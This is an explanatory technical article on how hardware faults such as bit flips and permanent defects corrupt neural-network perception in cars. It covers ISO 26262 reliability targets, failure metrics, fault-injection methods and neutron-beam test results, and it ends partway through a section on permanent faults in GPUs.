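# Protecting neural perception in cars against hardware faults: countermeasures and the reliability analysis that guides them

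## How hardware faults corrupt a car's perception network

Many cars steer within a lane, brake for obstacles or warn the driver using a neural network that processes camera, radar or lidar data. The network runs on chips, which occasionally store or compute a wrong value. A *hardware fault* is a physical malfunction in memory or logic that may cause such an error. Most faults have no effect on the car, but a few remove a pedestrian from the network's output or add an obstacle to an empty road, even when the software and camera are working correctly and the weather is good. Engineers have to work out which faults do harm, then protect the network with countermeasures that fit the car's limits on computing power, energy and cost.

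### From camera to steering wheel

*Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems* (Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual chain from sensors to actuators. Sensors deliver raw data. The perception stage, which contains the neural network, identifies objects, drivable road and lane lines in that data. A planner then picks a path, a controller converts the path into commands, and actuators turn the wheels or apply the brakes.

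A perception error can pass through this chain almost unchecked. In the lane-centring system that Hegde and colleagues simulated, software fits curves to the lane lines in the network's output and calculates the car's offset from the lane centre at a point ahead. The controller divides that offset by the look-ahead distance, takes the arctangent, and scales the result to get the steering angle, so a misplaced lane line leads directly to a wrong steering angle.

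The network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called *weights*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, write this as y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b), where xᵢ are the inputs, wᵢ are the weights and b is another stored constant. The result y, called an *activation*, is an input to the next layer. Training fixes the weights before the car leaves the factory, but the network computes new activations for every image.

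In a convolutional layer, the common type for images, a small group of weights called a filter slides across the input and produces one activation at each position. Each filter's activations form a grid called a *feature map*. Early maps mark lines and edges, and later layers combine these into shapes and then into evidence for whole objects. Because a filter applies the same weights at every position, one corrupted weight can disturb an entire feature map, whereas one corrupted activation initially affects only a single cell.

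A typical driving network has a backbone, a neck and several heads. In *YOLOP* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2021), a small open network that Hegde and colleagues also used, the *backbone* extracts feature maps from the image. The *neck* merges maps of different scales, which helps with objects of different sizes. Three *heads* produce the outputs. The detection head divides the image into a grid with three template boxes per cell, and computes a position, a size, class probabilities and a confidence score for each box. The other two heads label pixels as drivable road and as lane line. *Panoptic Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a survey, describes the same structure in several related networks. Because the heads share one backbone, a fault in the backbone can affect all three outputs, while a fault in the lane-line head does not affect object detection.

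### Where the faults come from

Cosmic rays produce showers of neutrons in the atmosphere, and about 13 per square centimetre reach the ground each hour at sea level. A neutron strike can flip a bit in memory or send a current spike through a logic circuit, and the spike causes an error only if a storage element captures it (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022, *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*). These errors are called *soft errors* because the chip usually suffers no damage.

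Electrical noise can have a similar effect. When the supply voltage dips, transistors switch more slowly, and a register may store a result before the calculation has settled. *AFarePart* (2025), a study of small neural-network chips, includes voltage noise, timing violations and radiation in its fault model.

Ageing permanently damages chips, as heat, current and electric fields gradually degrade their transistors and wiring. *Understanding Functional Safety FIT Base Failure Rate Estimates per IEC 62380*, by Bharat Rajaram of Texas Instruments, describes the standard picture of a chip's life: early failures from defects not caught in testing, a long middle period with a low and steady failure rate, then a steep rise as the chip wears out.

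Those early defects may be more common than engineers used to assume. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's data centres had defects that factory tests missed, at least ten times the published industry targets. About 1,000 per million gave wrong results without warning. These numbers may not carry over to automotive chips.

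Engineers express failure rates in *FIT* (failures in time), the expected number of failures in a billion hours of operation. Intel's *SEU Mitigation User Guide* (2024) gives the example of a chip at 5,000 FIT, which has one event every 200,000 hours (nearly 23 years) on average. The rates of independent parts add up, so ten such chips together have 50,000 FIT.

A rough calculation for YOLOP gives a similar figure. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021) uses a raw soft-error rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit for 16-nanometre chips. YOLOP has about 7.94 million weights, which take up about 254 megabits at 32 bits each, so an unprotected on-chip memory that held them all would have a rate of roughly 5,200 FIT. One driver would probably never experience a flipped weight, but a million cars, each driven an hour a day, would together have about five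 a day. Most of these flips are harmless, and the number of dangerous failures a car maker may allow depends on the function's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

Among defective processors already known to produce silent errors, Mitra and colleagues measured a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,200 hours.

### How long a fault lasts

A soft error in a calculation affects one frame. The wrong activation feeds into the later layers and may corrupt the output, but the next image overwrites it. At 20 frames per second, the rate Hegde and colleagues used in their simulations, the error is gone from the network after a twentieth of a second.

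A flipped bit in a stored weight remains after the disturbance that caused it has passed. The memory cell still works normally, but the network uses the wrong weight on every frame until software reloads the correct one. At 20 frames per second, an hour without a reload affects 72,000 frames. Reloading can take little power. For several robot chips that check planned movements for collisions, *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* assumes a refresh after every 3,600 checks, with a power overhead within 1%.

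Reloading does not fix a *permanent fault*, because the circuit has failed. Researchers often model one as a bit that stays at 0 or 1 regardless of what the program writes to it. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) simulated 1,000 such faults in the weights of the object detector YOLOv3 and 1,000 in its activations, using a 126-frame driving video. They tested only the bits likely to do harm, then rescaled the results to all 32 bits. By this estimate, about 3% of the weight faults and 1.8% of the activation faults produced phantom objects that persisted from frame to frame.

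Real defects can be less regular than a stuck bit. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) reports that on faulty Google servers, the same instruction with the same inputs sometimes gave different results, depending on the processor's state. A permanent fault can therefore look like an occasional soft error, and a single quick retry may not expose it.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

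How much a bit flip matters depends heavily on which bit it is. A 32-bit floating-point number (FP32) has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value, for ordinary numbers, is

±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127).

A weight of 0.5 has a fraction of zero and an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent to 11111110, or 254, and the weight to 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by about one part in eight million.

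| Format | Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| FP32 | Next exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| FP32 | Sign bit | −0.5 |
| FP32 | Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |
| 8-bit integer, step 1/128 | Top bit | −0.5 |
| 8-bit integer, step 1/128 | Lowest bit | about 0.508 |

Trained weights cluster around zero, so a weight's top exponent bit is normally 0, and flipping it makes the weight enormous. Qutub and colleagues found that almost all the harmful weight flips were in this bit. For activations, flips in the three highest exponent bits caused most of the phantom objects. Flips in the fraction bits had no relevant effect.

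Many neural-network chips store weights as 8-bit integers instead of floating-point numbers. Each integer counts steps of a fixed size. With a step of 1/128, the weight 0.5 is stored as 64, and a single bit flip can change it by at most 128 steps, or 1.0. The smallest possible error is larger than in FP32, but the largest is about 38 orders of magnitude smaller. This limit applies only to the stored 8-bit value. Chips commonly add up the products of weights and inputs in wider registers, where a flipped high bit can cause a larger error.

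### From a wrong number to a wrong detection

Suppose the weight that has become 1.7 × 10^38 belongs to a filter in the backbone. Where the filter multiplies an activation of zero, the product is still zero, so the fault has no effect. Where the sum is hugely negative, many networks replace it with zero before the next layer, which may or may not change the result. A hugely positive sum passes to the next layer, and any layer that keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood will select it. If the input is 2 or more, the product exceeds what FP32 can represent and becomes infinity. Later arithmetic, such as infinity minus infinity, then gives "not a number" (NaN).

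Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues sort the possible results of a fault as follows.

A fault is *masked* when it has no effect on the output. The program may never use the corrupted value, or later layers may cancel the error. Hegde and colleagues extend the idea to the whole car, where the controller or the vehicle's dynamics can absorb an error that reaches the network's output.

A *detected unrecoverable error* (DUE) is a crash, a hang or an alarm, such as one raised when a check finds a NaN. The car loses the result, but other parts of the system can respond. In neutron-beam tests on graphics processors, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that DUEs were more frequent than silent errors in every configuration they tested.

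In *silent data corruption* (SDC), the program finishes normally but produces a wrong output without warning. An SDC is *tolerable* if it only shifts numbers in the output, for instance by moving the box around a pedestrian a few pixels. It is *critical* if it changes what the network detects or how it classifies an object.

*Can we Rely on Self-Driving Cars* (Rech, 2022) shows examples of critical errors from neutron-beam tests. In one, the network misses a person it should have detected with 99% confidence. In another, it reports an elephant with 99% confidence where there is none. Detectors discard boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold, so an error can remove a pedestrian from the output just by pushing the score under that threshold, even without an extreme value in the last layer. The car may then fail to brake. A fault that pushes a score over the threshold creates a phantom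 object, which can make the car stop unnecessarily with traffic behind it.

Qutub and colleagues injected one random bit flip per image into three object detectors. The number of false or missed objects changed in only 0.4% to 1.8% of images when the flip hit an activation, and in 1.5% to 4.2% when it hit a weight. But the damage in those images could be severe. For YOLOv3 on the KITTI street scenes, a harmful activation flip added 36 false objects on average and removed 41% of the correct detections. These results are for single flips, but a particle striking a real graphics processor can corrupt a whole block of values at once.

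### Why not duplicate everything?

The obvious defence is to run the network twice and compare the outputs, or three times and take the majority result. Rech calls replication "very costly" and warns that it might not always work. Mitra and colleagues point to large overheads in energy, time and chip area, and *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) notes the loss of power efficiency. Wu and colleagues ran YOLOP at 23 frames per second on the Jetson TX2, an embedded computer, and running every frame twice would cut that to 11 or 12. Methods with less overhead each cover part of the problem. Range checks catch implausible activations, and fault-aware training makes the network less sensitive to errors. Error-correcting codes protect memory, while checksums test calculations. Designers can also duplicate or harden selected layers or circuits, add a second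 computer, run periodic self-tests, or compare results across frames and sensors. No car has the resources to apply all of these everywhere, so designers have to decide which parts of the network and its hardware need protection most, and which method protects each of them well enough to justify its overhead.

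## Setting the reliability target

How much protection a network needs depends on how much harm its failure could do. Car makers assess this using ISO 26262, the industry's standard for *functional safety*, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The standard is not law in the United States or the European Union, but Schildbach (2018) notes in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that a manufacturer facing a liability claim has a stronger case if its safety work met the industry's best practice.

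### From a hazard to an ASIL

The analysis starts with a function of the vehicle, such as emergency braking, rather than with a chip. The function includes at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator. Engineers list the ways it could malfunction, consider each malfunction in different driving situations, and give every resulting hazardous event three scores:

- *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
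- *Exposure* is how often the car is in that situation, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently).
- *Controllability* is how well an average driver could still avoid the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible).

The sum of the three scores gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Events with a lower sum, or with any score of zero, need only ordinary quality management.

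If emergency braking fails to respond to a pedestrian in city traffic, a team might score the event S3 and E4. If the driver is watching the road and can usually brake in time, controllability might be C2, which gives a sum of 9 and ASIL C. If the car is driving itself and the person behind the wheel is reading, controllability becomes C3 and the event is ASIL D, so the same network on the same chip has to meet a stricter target. Schildbach expects stricter targets generally in cars at automation level 3 or higher, where the driver may be unable to step in.

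Each hazardous event leads to at least one *safety goal*, such as braking for a pedestrian in the car's path. The hardware that serves the goal inherits the goal's ASIL, although the standard allows lower levels for redundant parts that are sufficiently independent of each other.

### Three metrics for random failures

An ASIL has numerical targets for random hardware failures. Engineers check a design against these targets using the failure rate λ, in FIT, of each part that matters to the safety goal.

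The *single-point fault metric* (SPFM) is the share of the total failure rate that cannot violate the safety goal on its own. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering safety-critical systems, gives the formula as

SPFM = 1 − Σ(λSPF + λRF) / Σλ

Here λSPF is the rate of *single-point faults*, which occur in parts with no safety mechanism and lead directly to a violation. λRF is the rate of *residual faults*, which a part's safety mechanism does not catch. If a memory has 1,000 FIT of dangerous faults and its error-correcting code has a diagnostic coverage of 99%, the residual rate is 10 FIT.

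A safety mechanism can itself break, and the car may then run normally for months until a second fault occurs that the mechanism should have caught. The *latent fault metric* (LFM) addresses this. A *multiple-point fault* does harm only in combination with another fault, and it is *latent* if neither the diagnostics nor the driver notices it. In *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* the formula is

LFM = Σ(λMPF,noticed + λS) / Σ(λMPF + λS)

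where λMPF is the rate of all multiple-point faults, λMPF,noticed is the rate of those that the diagnostics or the driver notice, and λS is the rate of safe faults, which cannot contribute to a violation.

Both of these metrics are ratios, so a chip with a very high failure rate can still pass. The *probabilistic metric for random hardware failures* (PMHF) sets an absolute limit. *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, a set of online notes, expresses it as a sum:

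PMHF = λSPF + λRF + λDPF,latent

The last term is the rate at which a latent fault and a second fault together violate the safety goal.

| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPFM | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| LFM | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| PMHF | 100 FIT | 100 FIT | 10 FIT |

The chip maker Infineon describes the standard's tables as a "possible source" for the targets, so a manufacturer could justify other values. The standard also offers an alternative to the PMHF, in which engineers evaluate each cause of a violation separately.

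In an invented example, a perception computer has a total failure rate of 1,000 FIT. Of this, 600 FIT come from faults that would violate the safety goal unless a mechanism caught them, 100 FIT from faults in the checking circuits, and 300 FIT from safe faults. The mechanisms catch 98.5% of the dangerous faults, which leaves 9 FIT residual and an SPFM of 99.1%. Half of the faults in the checking circuits go unnoticed, so 50 FIT are latent and the LFM is about 95%. Over 10,000 hours of driving, the chance of an unnoticed fault in the checking circuits reaches 0.05%, so combinations of two faults add at most 0.3 FIT. The computer meets all three ASIL D targets, but its PMHF of just over 9 FIT leaves less than 1 FIT for the camera, the brakes and the rest of the function.

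At 10 FIT, a fleet of a million cars, each driven an hour a day, would average one violation every 100 days. Schildbach considers such rates too high for the public to accept in automated vehicles. He sees them as goals for the development process and believes the finished systems do far better.

### The time available to react

A safety mechanism must also detect a fault and bring the car to a safe state within the *fault-tolerant time interval* (FTTI). This is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes.

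The interval depends on the hazard. A wrong steering command leaves much less time on a motorway than in a car park. For phantom objects, Qutub and colleagues assumed a critical reaction time of about 0.5 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres. Their video ran at 30 frames per second, so the window held 15 frames, and they treated a phantom as persistent if it appeared in at least 10 of them.

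Suppose the FTTI is also 0.5 seconds and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond. That leaves 0.3 seconds for everything before the brakes, or six frames at 20 frames per second. A range check inside the network can catch an extreme activation before the frame is finished. Repeating the calculation takes about one more frame, and a check that requires three consecutive frames to agree uses half the available time. A memory test that runs once a minute is much too slow, since the network could use a corrupted weight for 1,200 frames before the test found it. The test can still be useful for latent faults, which have a separate and usually much longer limit, the *multiple-point fault detection interval*.

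Detecting a fault may not be enough to keep a car safe. Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 was written mainly for functions that are safe once they switch off. A lane-keeping assistant can sound a warning and hand the steering back to an attentive driver, but a driverless car in moving traffic has to keep steering. If its perception computer takes several seconds to restart, the car needs to be able to correct the error or have a second system take over, however quickly it detects the fault.

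### Failures that ISO 26262 does not cover

A network can miss a pedestrian because of a flipped bit, or because it never learned to recognise people in dark clothing at night. The output may look the same, but different standards apply. ISO 26262 covers the flipped bit, while ISO 21448, on the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers hazards from inadequate specifications or performance, such as poor recognition at night. The scope of ISO 21448 excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers (ISO, 2022).

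ISO/PAS 8800, on road vehicles and artificial intelligence, covers both kinds of failure. It addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements, including the trained model (ISO, 2024). It describes properties that manufacturers can use to argue that an AI system is safe, and the contents list of a 2024 ISO draft includes sections on metrics and thresholds, system architecture and data. However, it does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, so engineers still have to work out what a bit flip does to a detector and how much of the failure budget the detector may use.

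All of these documents are under revision. The hardware part of ISO 26262 is in its second edition (ISO, 2018). A 12-week ballot on the draft third edition opened on 14 October 2026, and *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (UL Solutions, 2024) predicted publication in 2027. The second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 is a *publicly available specification*, a preliminary form of standard. In October 2026 ISO registered projects for a full ISO 8800 series, starting with one part on definitions and one on general requirements.

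### A budget for one accelerator

A limit of 10 FIT for a braking function does not tell a chip designer how often a neural-network accelerator may give a wrong answer. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues, in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, made the conversion for a small commercial accelerator. They assumed that the whole chip may have 10 FIT under ASIL D, and gave the accelerator a share of this in proportion to its area. In its smallest configuration, they put that share at 0.12 of a chip like the one Tesla uses for driving. Their slowest network took 0.3 milliseconds per *inference*, meaning one run of the network on one input. The calculation is:

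1. 10 FIT × 0.12 = 1.2 FIT, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.
2. 0.3 milliseconds = 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ hours.
3. 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ × 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ = 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ failures per inference.

The paper gives 0.12 FIT for the first step, which appears to be a decimal error, because its final figure of 0.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ matches 1.2 FIT. By this measure, all four configurations of the accelerator met the targets for ASIL B and C but missed the one for ASIL D. Tyagi and colleagues then found a protection scheme that allowed the accelerator to meet the ASIL D target.

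The starting figure of 10 FIT is questionable because ISO 26262 applies it to violations of a safety goal, and the whole function has to share it. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine) places the violation at the top of a fault tree, with the failures of individual parts below it. If sensors, brakes and other electronics accounted for 7 FIT, the chip would have 3 FIT left, and the accelerator's allowance would fall to 0.36 FIT, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ per inference. Permanent faults would also need part of that allowance, but the study compares the whole allowance with soft errors alone.

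Other assumptions make the target stricter than it needs to be. The study counts every wrong label as a failure, but many wrong labels would never violate a safety goal. The conversion also assumes that the accelerator runs continuously and completes 12 million inferences an hour. A camera network that processes 20 frames per second completes only 72,000, so 1.2 FIT would allow about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ failures per frame.

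Area is a poor basis for dividing the budget. If a manufacturer put the same accelerator on a chip twice as large, the accelerator's allowance would halve, although its errors would be just as dangerous. Area also reveals little about vulnerability. In the study's measurements, the unit that applies activation functions is almost the same size as the unit that directs data through the accelerator, but errors in the second are far more likely to change the result. Designers could instead allocate the budget by measured vulnerability and leave more of it to the circuits that are most expensive to protect, as long as the total stays within the limit for the safety goal.

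### What counts as a failure?

All of these calculations depend on which errors the engineers count as failures. Under the strictest definition, any change in the network's output is a failure. This is easy to test, because a program can compare the output bit by bit with that of a fault-free run. But the definition includes a confidence score that moves from 0.91 to 0.90, so a designer could use much of the chip's area and power to prevent errors that have no effect on the car.

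A more useful criterion for a detector is whether a fault makes it miss a real object or report a phantom one. Similarly, for image classification, Tyagi and colleagues counted an error only if it changed the network's top-ranked label. They caution that each task needs its own criterion, because tasks differ in how many errors they mask.

The criterion closest to a safety goal is whether the car makes an unsafe manoeuvre. It excludes a phantom that lasts for one frame and a lost car that is parked far from the road. However, the outcome depends on the speed, the traffic and the planner, so engineers have to test many driving situations, and a change to the planning software can make their results out of date. Lost and phantom objects are a practical compromise for comparing detectors or countermeasures, provided the metric counts them properly.

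### Why average precision can mislead

Researchers usually score detectors by *average precision* (AP). A program first matches predicted boxes to real objects. In the common version, AP50, a match requires the right class and an *intersection over union* of at least 0.5, meaning that the two boxes share at least half of the area they cover together. The program then ranks all predictions of a class across the test set by confidence. Going down the list, it calculates *precision*, the share of predictions so far that are correct, and *recall*, the share of real objects found so far. The AP for that class is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and the final score is the average over all classes.

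AP pools the objects from every image, so a severe failure in a few images can have little effect on the score. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images with ten objects each, and a fault erases every object in three images. The detector misses 30 more objects out of 10,000, so recall falls by at most 0.3 percentage points, even though the detector would have reported an empty road in all three images.

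Qutub and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on the KITTI street scenes. Single bit flips in activations changed AP50 by less than 0.1%, but in 0.7% of the images, the detector lost about a third of the objects it had found correctly without the fault.

AP can also exaggerate the damage. In the detector YOLOv3, flipped weights cut AP50 on KITTI from 89.4% to 34.4%, although they changed the detections in only a few per cent of the images. Each corrupted image gained 59 phantom objects on average, and the average confidence of the detections in these images rose from 0.52 to nearly 1.00. The phantoms therefore ranked above most of the correct detections from the whole test set and lowered precision from the start of the precision-recall curve. Phantoms with low confidence rank at the bottom and hardly affect AP, even if there are many.

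### Counting corrupted images

To avoid these problems, Qutub and colleagues proposed the *Image-wise Vulnerability Metric for Object Detection* (IVMOD). They run the detector on each image with and without a fault, and match its boxes to the real objects without ranking them by confidence. They then count the *false positives* (FP, phantom objects) and *false negatives* (FN, missed objects) in both runs. The main metric is the share of images in which either count changes:

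IVMOD_SDC = (number of images where FP or FN changes, with no infinity or NaN) / (number of images)

A companion metric, IVMOD_DUE, is the share of images in which an infinity or NaN appears. The silent-corruption metric counts an image once, regardless of how many phantom detections the fault adds or how confident they are. By this measure, activation flips silently corrupted 0.4% to 0.7% of images for Faster R-CNN, and weight flips corrupted 1.5% to 1.8%, while AP50 changed by no more than about 0.8%.

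The metric varies between studies. *Global Clipper* (2024), a later study of transformer-based detectors by some of the same researchers, counts infinities and NaNs together with silent errors. If 30 of 100 images show either kind of error, the score is 30%. This score is not directly comparable with IVMOD_SDC because it includes errors that software can easily detect.

IVMOD also has weaknesses. It gives the same weight to a phantom object in the sky as to the loss of every pedestrian on a crossing. Because it compares counts, it misses a fault that removes one phantom and creates another elsewhere. It also counts a fault that corrects one of the detector's mistakes as a corruption.

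Qutub and colleagues recommend always reporting measures of severity, such as the image area that phantom objects cover. With activation faults, YOLOv3 produced an average of 333 phantoms per corrupted image on the everyday photographs of the COCO dataset and only 36 on KITTI. But the KITTI phantoms were larger and covered 62.5% of the image, compared with 36.8% for COCO, so they left a planner less free road. When Qutub and colleagues counted only persistent phantoms that covered more than 15% of the image, the share of permanent activation faults counted as harmful fell from 1.8% to 0.9%, while the share for weight faults fell only from 3% to 2.9%.

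The choice of criterion can determine whether a design meets its FIT budget. If every bit flip counts as a failure, the unprotected weight memory estimated earlier for YOLOP, with a raw rate of about 5,200 FIT, is far over any limit. If only flips that change the set of detected objects count, and they make up 1.5% to 4.2% of the total, as in the weight tests of Qutub and colleagues, the rate falls to between 78 and 218 FIT. The lower figure is within the 100 FIT limit for ASIL B and C but leaves only 22 FIT for the rest of the function, and the higher one is more than double the limit. Both may be too low, because those tests removed the fault after a single image, whereas a flipped weight in a car persists until the next reload.

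## Choosing a fault model and a way to inject faults

The estimate of 78 to 218 FIT for YOLOP's weights assumes that a fault flips one bit of one stored weight. Engineers call such an assumption a *fault model*. A single flip describes many memory errors fairly well, but a fault in the circuits that calculate results or schedule work can corrupt a whole block of values or set them to zero. To learn what faults do to a network, engineers cause them on purpose and observe the output, which is called *fault injection*.

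### Levels of injection

| Level | What it reaches | Cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle beam | Every circuit in the beam | Time at a neutron source, and a finished chip | Where the fault began; the effects of ageing |
| Logic gates | Every gate and wire in the simulated circuit | Up to millions of computer hours, and access to the design | In practice, the effect on a full network |
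| Register-transfer design | Every register and signal | Hours per fault for a full program | Details of individual gates |
| Machine instructions | Registers and results that a program can access | Seconds per fault on a real processor | Faults inside schedulers and other hidden circuits; most crashes |
| Weights and activations | The numbers in the network | Little more than a normal run | How the hardware spreads or masks a fault |

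In a beam test, a chip runs the network while neutrons strike it, and a program compares each output with the correct one. In their 2022 study, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, roughly a billion times the natural rate at sea level. They kept errors below one per 1,000 runs so that two particles would almost never disturb the same run, which let them scale the results down to natural conditions. The error rates are realistic because the beam also reaches circuits that no program can access. But the engineers see only the final output, so they cannot tell whether a fault in a multiplier or in the scheduler made the network miss a pedestrian.

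Simulation lets engineers trace a fault's path through the hardware. At the gate level, they work from the *netlist*, which lists every logic gate and connection in a circuit, and can force any wire to 0 or 1. Simulating at this level is extremely slow. Testing LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, on a gate-level model of a graphics processor (GPU) would take more than 10,000 days, according to an estimate in *Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management* (Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues, 2023).

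A *register-transfer level* (RTL) model describes how data moves between registers at each clock tick, without modelling individual gates. It is still too slow for a full detector. Fernandes dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection* that their 48,000 injections into full programs would have taken 54 years at this level. They therefore used the RTL model only for single instructions and a small matrix multiplication, and recorded the resulting errors. They then injected those errors into full programs on a real GPU, which took 350 hours, or about 26 seconds per injection.

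For the second step they used NVBitFI, a tool that changes the result of a machine instruction while a program runs. Injection at this level is fast enough for detectors such as YOLOv3, but it greatly underestimates crashes and hangs. In *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, Fernandes dos Santos, Sastry Hari and colleagues (2021) compared beam results for 15 programs with predictions from instruction-level injection. Injection gives only the chance that a fault does harm, so they multiplied it by beam-measured failure rates for individual instructions and memory. For silent errors, most predictions were within a factor of five of the beam results. For crashes and hangs, the beam rates were on average 60 to 46,700 times the predicted rates, depending on the GPU and its memory protection. Most crashes apparently began in circuits that the injector could not reach.

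Injecting faults into weights and activations is the simplest method because it doesn't require a particular chip. PyTorchFI and TensorFI are common tools for this. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) adapts a version of TensorFI to flip bits in the weights of networks that label every pixel of an image, in both 32-bit and 8-bit formats. This tests soft errors in weight memory directly, since the injected error is the same as the fault, but it reveals little about faults in the rest of the chip.

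*ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference the hardware makes in a *systolic array*, the grid of multiply-and-add units, each passing numbers to its neighbours, that many neural-network accelerators use. Its tool runs the network in ordinary software and simulates the array at RTL only for the small block of the calculation that the fault hits. On average, this was 569 times as fast as simulating the whole chip and only 6% slower than injecting faults in software alone.

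In tests of ten 8-bit image classifiers, bit flips injected in software changed the top label in 2.98% of runs on average, while faults in the array did so in 0.55%, because the hardware masked many of them. The gap varied too much between models to correct with a fixed factor. For the small transformer DeiT-T, the rates were 9.95% with software injection and 0.91% with faults in the array, while for GoogLeNet they were 0.97% and 0.61%.

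Software-only injection therefore overestimated the danger on this accelerator. On GPUs, injecting single bit flips has underestimated it, because real faults often corrupt many values together.

### What the neutron beam revealed

In the 2022 beam tests, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN and the classifier ResNet on NVIDIA's Tesla K40 and V100 GPUs. Both GPUs are old and neither is an automotive chip, but the study is still useful because it compares real particle strikes with injected faults on the same detector.

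With error-correcting code (ECC) on, 61% of YOLOv1's silent errors on the K40 were critical, the highest share measured. With ECC off, the share was 8%. For Faster R-CNN, it was 25% with ECC and 5% without. YOLOv3 was tested only on the V100 with ECC on, and its share was 21% in 16-bit arithmetic and 27% in 32-bit.

ECC reduced the total rate of silent errors in YOLOv1, Faster R-CNN and ResNet by 14% to 22%, but it did not reduce the rate of critical ones. The YOLOv1 figures imply that critical errors became about six times as frequent with ECC on, but ECC is unlikely to have caused this. The safer conclusion is that ECC gave no measurable protection against critical errors in these tests.

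The likely reason is that ECC covers registers, caches and shared memory, where many flips would have been harmless to the network anyway. It does not cover the scheduler or the arithmetic units. To see what faults in those parts do, the researchers also ran plain matrix multiplications in the beam, since these make up 70% to 86% of the operations in the networks they tested. A single particle usually corrupted several elements of the result, often in a line or a rectangular block. ECC mainly removed isolated errors and lines, so blocks made up a larger share of the errors that remained. Blocks are potentially the most harmful pattern, because the next layer receives a whole patch of wrong activations.

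### When 32 threads fail together

Blocks of errors arise from the way a GPU works. It runs a program as thousands of parallel *threads*, which NVIDIA's chips group into *warps* of 32. One scheduler controls each warp, and all the threads in it execute the same instruction.

In the 2021 RTL simulations, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that silent errors from scheduler faults affected an average of 28 of the 32 threads, while those from faults in the ordinary arithmetic units affected only one. When the threads together computed an 8×8 tile of a matrix product, about 55% of the silent errors from scheduler faults corrupted all or nearly all of the tile.

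For the 2022 study, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues modified NVBitFI to imitate such failures, and tested four fault models on YOLOv3:

- *Single bit flip*: one bit changes in the result of one instruction.
- *Single random value*: a random number replaces the result of one instruction.
- *Warp random value*: random numbers replace a result in all 32 threads of a warp.
- *Warp zero value*: zeros replace a result in all 32 threads.

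In 32-bit arithmetic, the content of the corrupted values mattered at least as much as their number. Warp-wide random values caused critical errors in 50.1% of injections, and single random values did so in 39.0%. Warp-wide zeros changed the output at all in only 4.0% of injections, and single bit flips did so in 2.9%.

Combining all four models produced critical errors 8.66 times as often as single bit flips alone, and the resulting rate was close to the share seen under the beam. In 16-bit arithmetic the factor was 3.53. A team relying on single flips would have greatly underestimated how often a fault makes YOLOv3 miss an object or detect one that isn't there.

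The agreement with the beam results does not prove that the mixture of faults was right. The researchers injected 2,000 faults for each fault model, but real faults may not divide equally among the four models. They also chose test images on which the beam had already caused critical errors. Choosing a better mixture for another chip would require data on how often each of its circuits fails.

The RTL study also supports the main finding. In LeNet, no single bit flip changed the predicted digit, but a corrupted tile did in 20% of injections. In YOLOv3, 15% of the corrupted tiles caused critical errors. The study's GPU model was based on the G80, a much older NVIDIA design, so the exact error patterns may differ on current chips.

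### Zeros and multi-bit errors from permanent faults

All of these patterns come from soft errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, published in May 2026 by Tung, Huang and colleagues at NVIDIA, is a large study of permanent faults. The team reduced the gate-level design of a data-centre GPU to two *streaming multiprocessors*, the blocks that contain the schedulers and arithmetic units. They forced one wire at a time to 0 or 1 and ran 63 micro-benchmarks, small programs that each test one operation in one number format. After each run they compared the output memory with that of a fault-free run.

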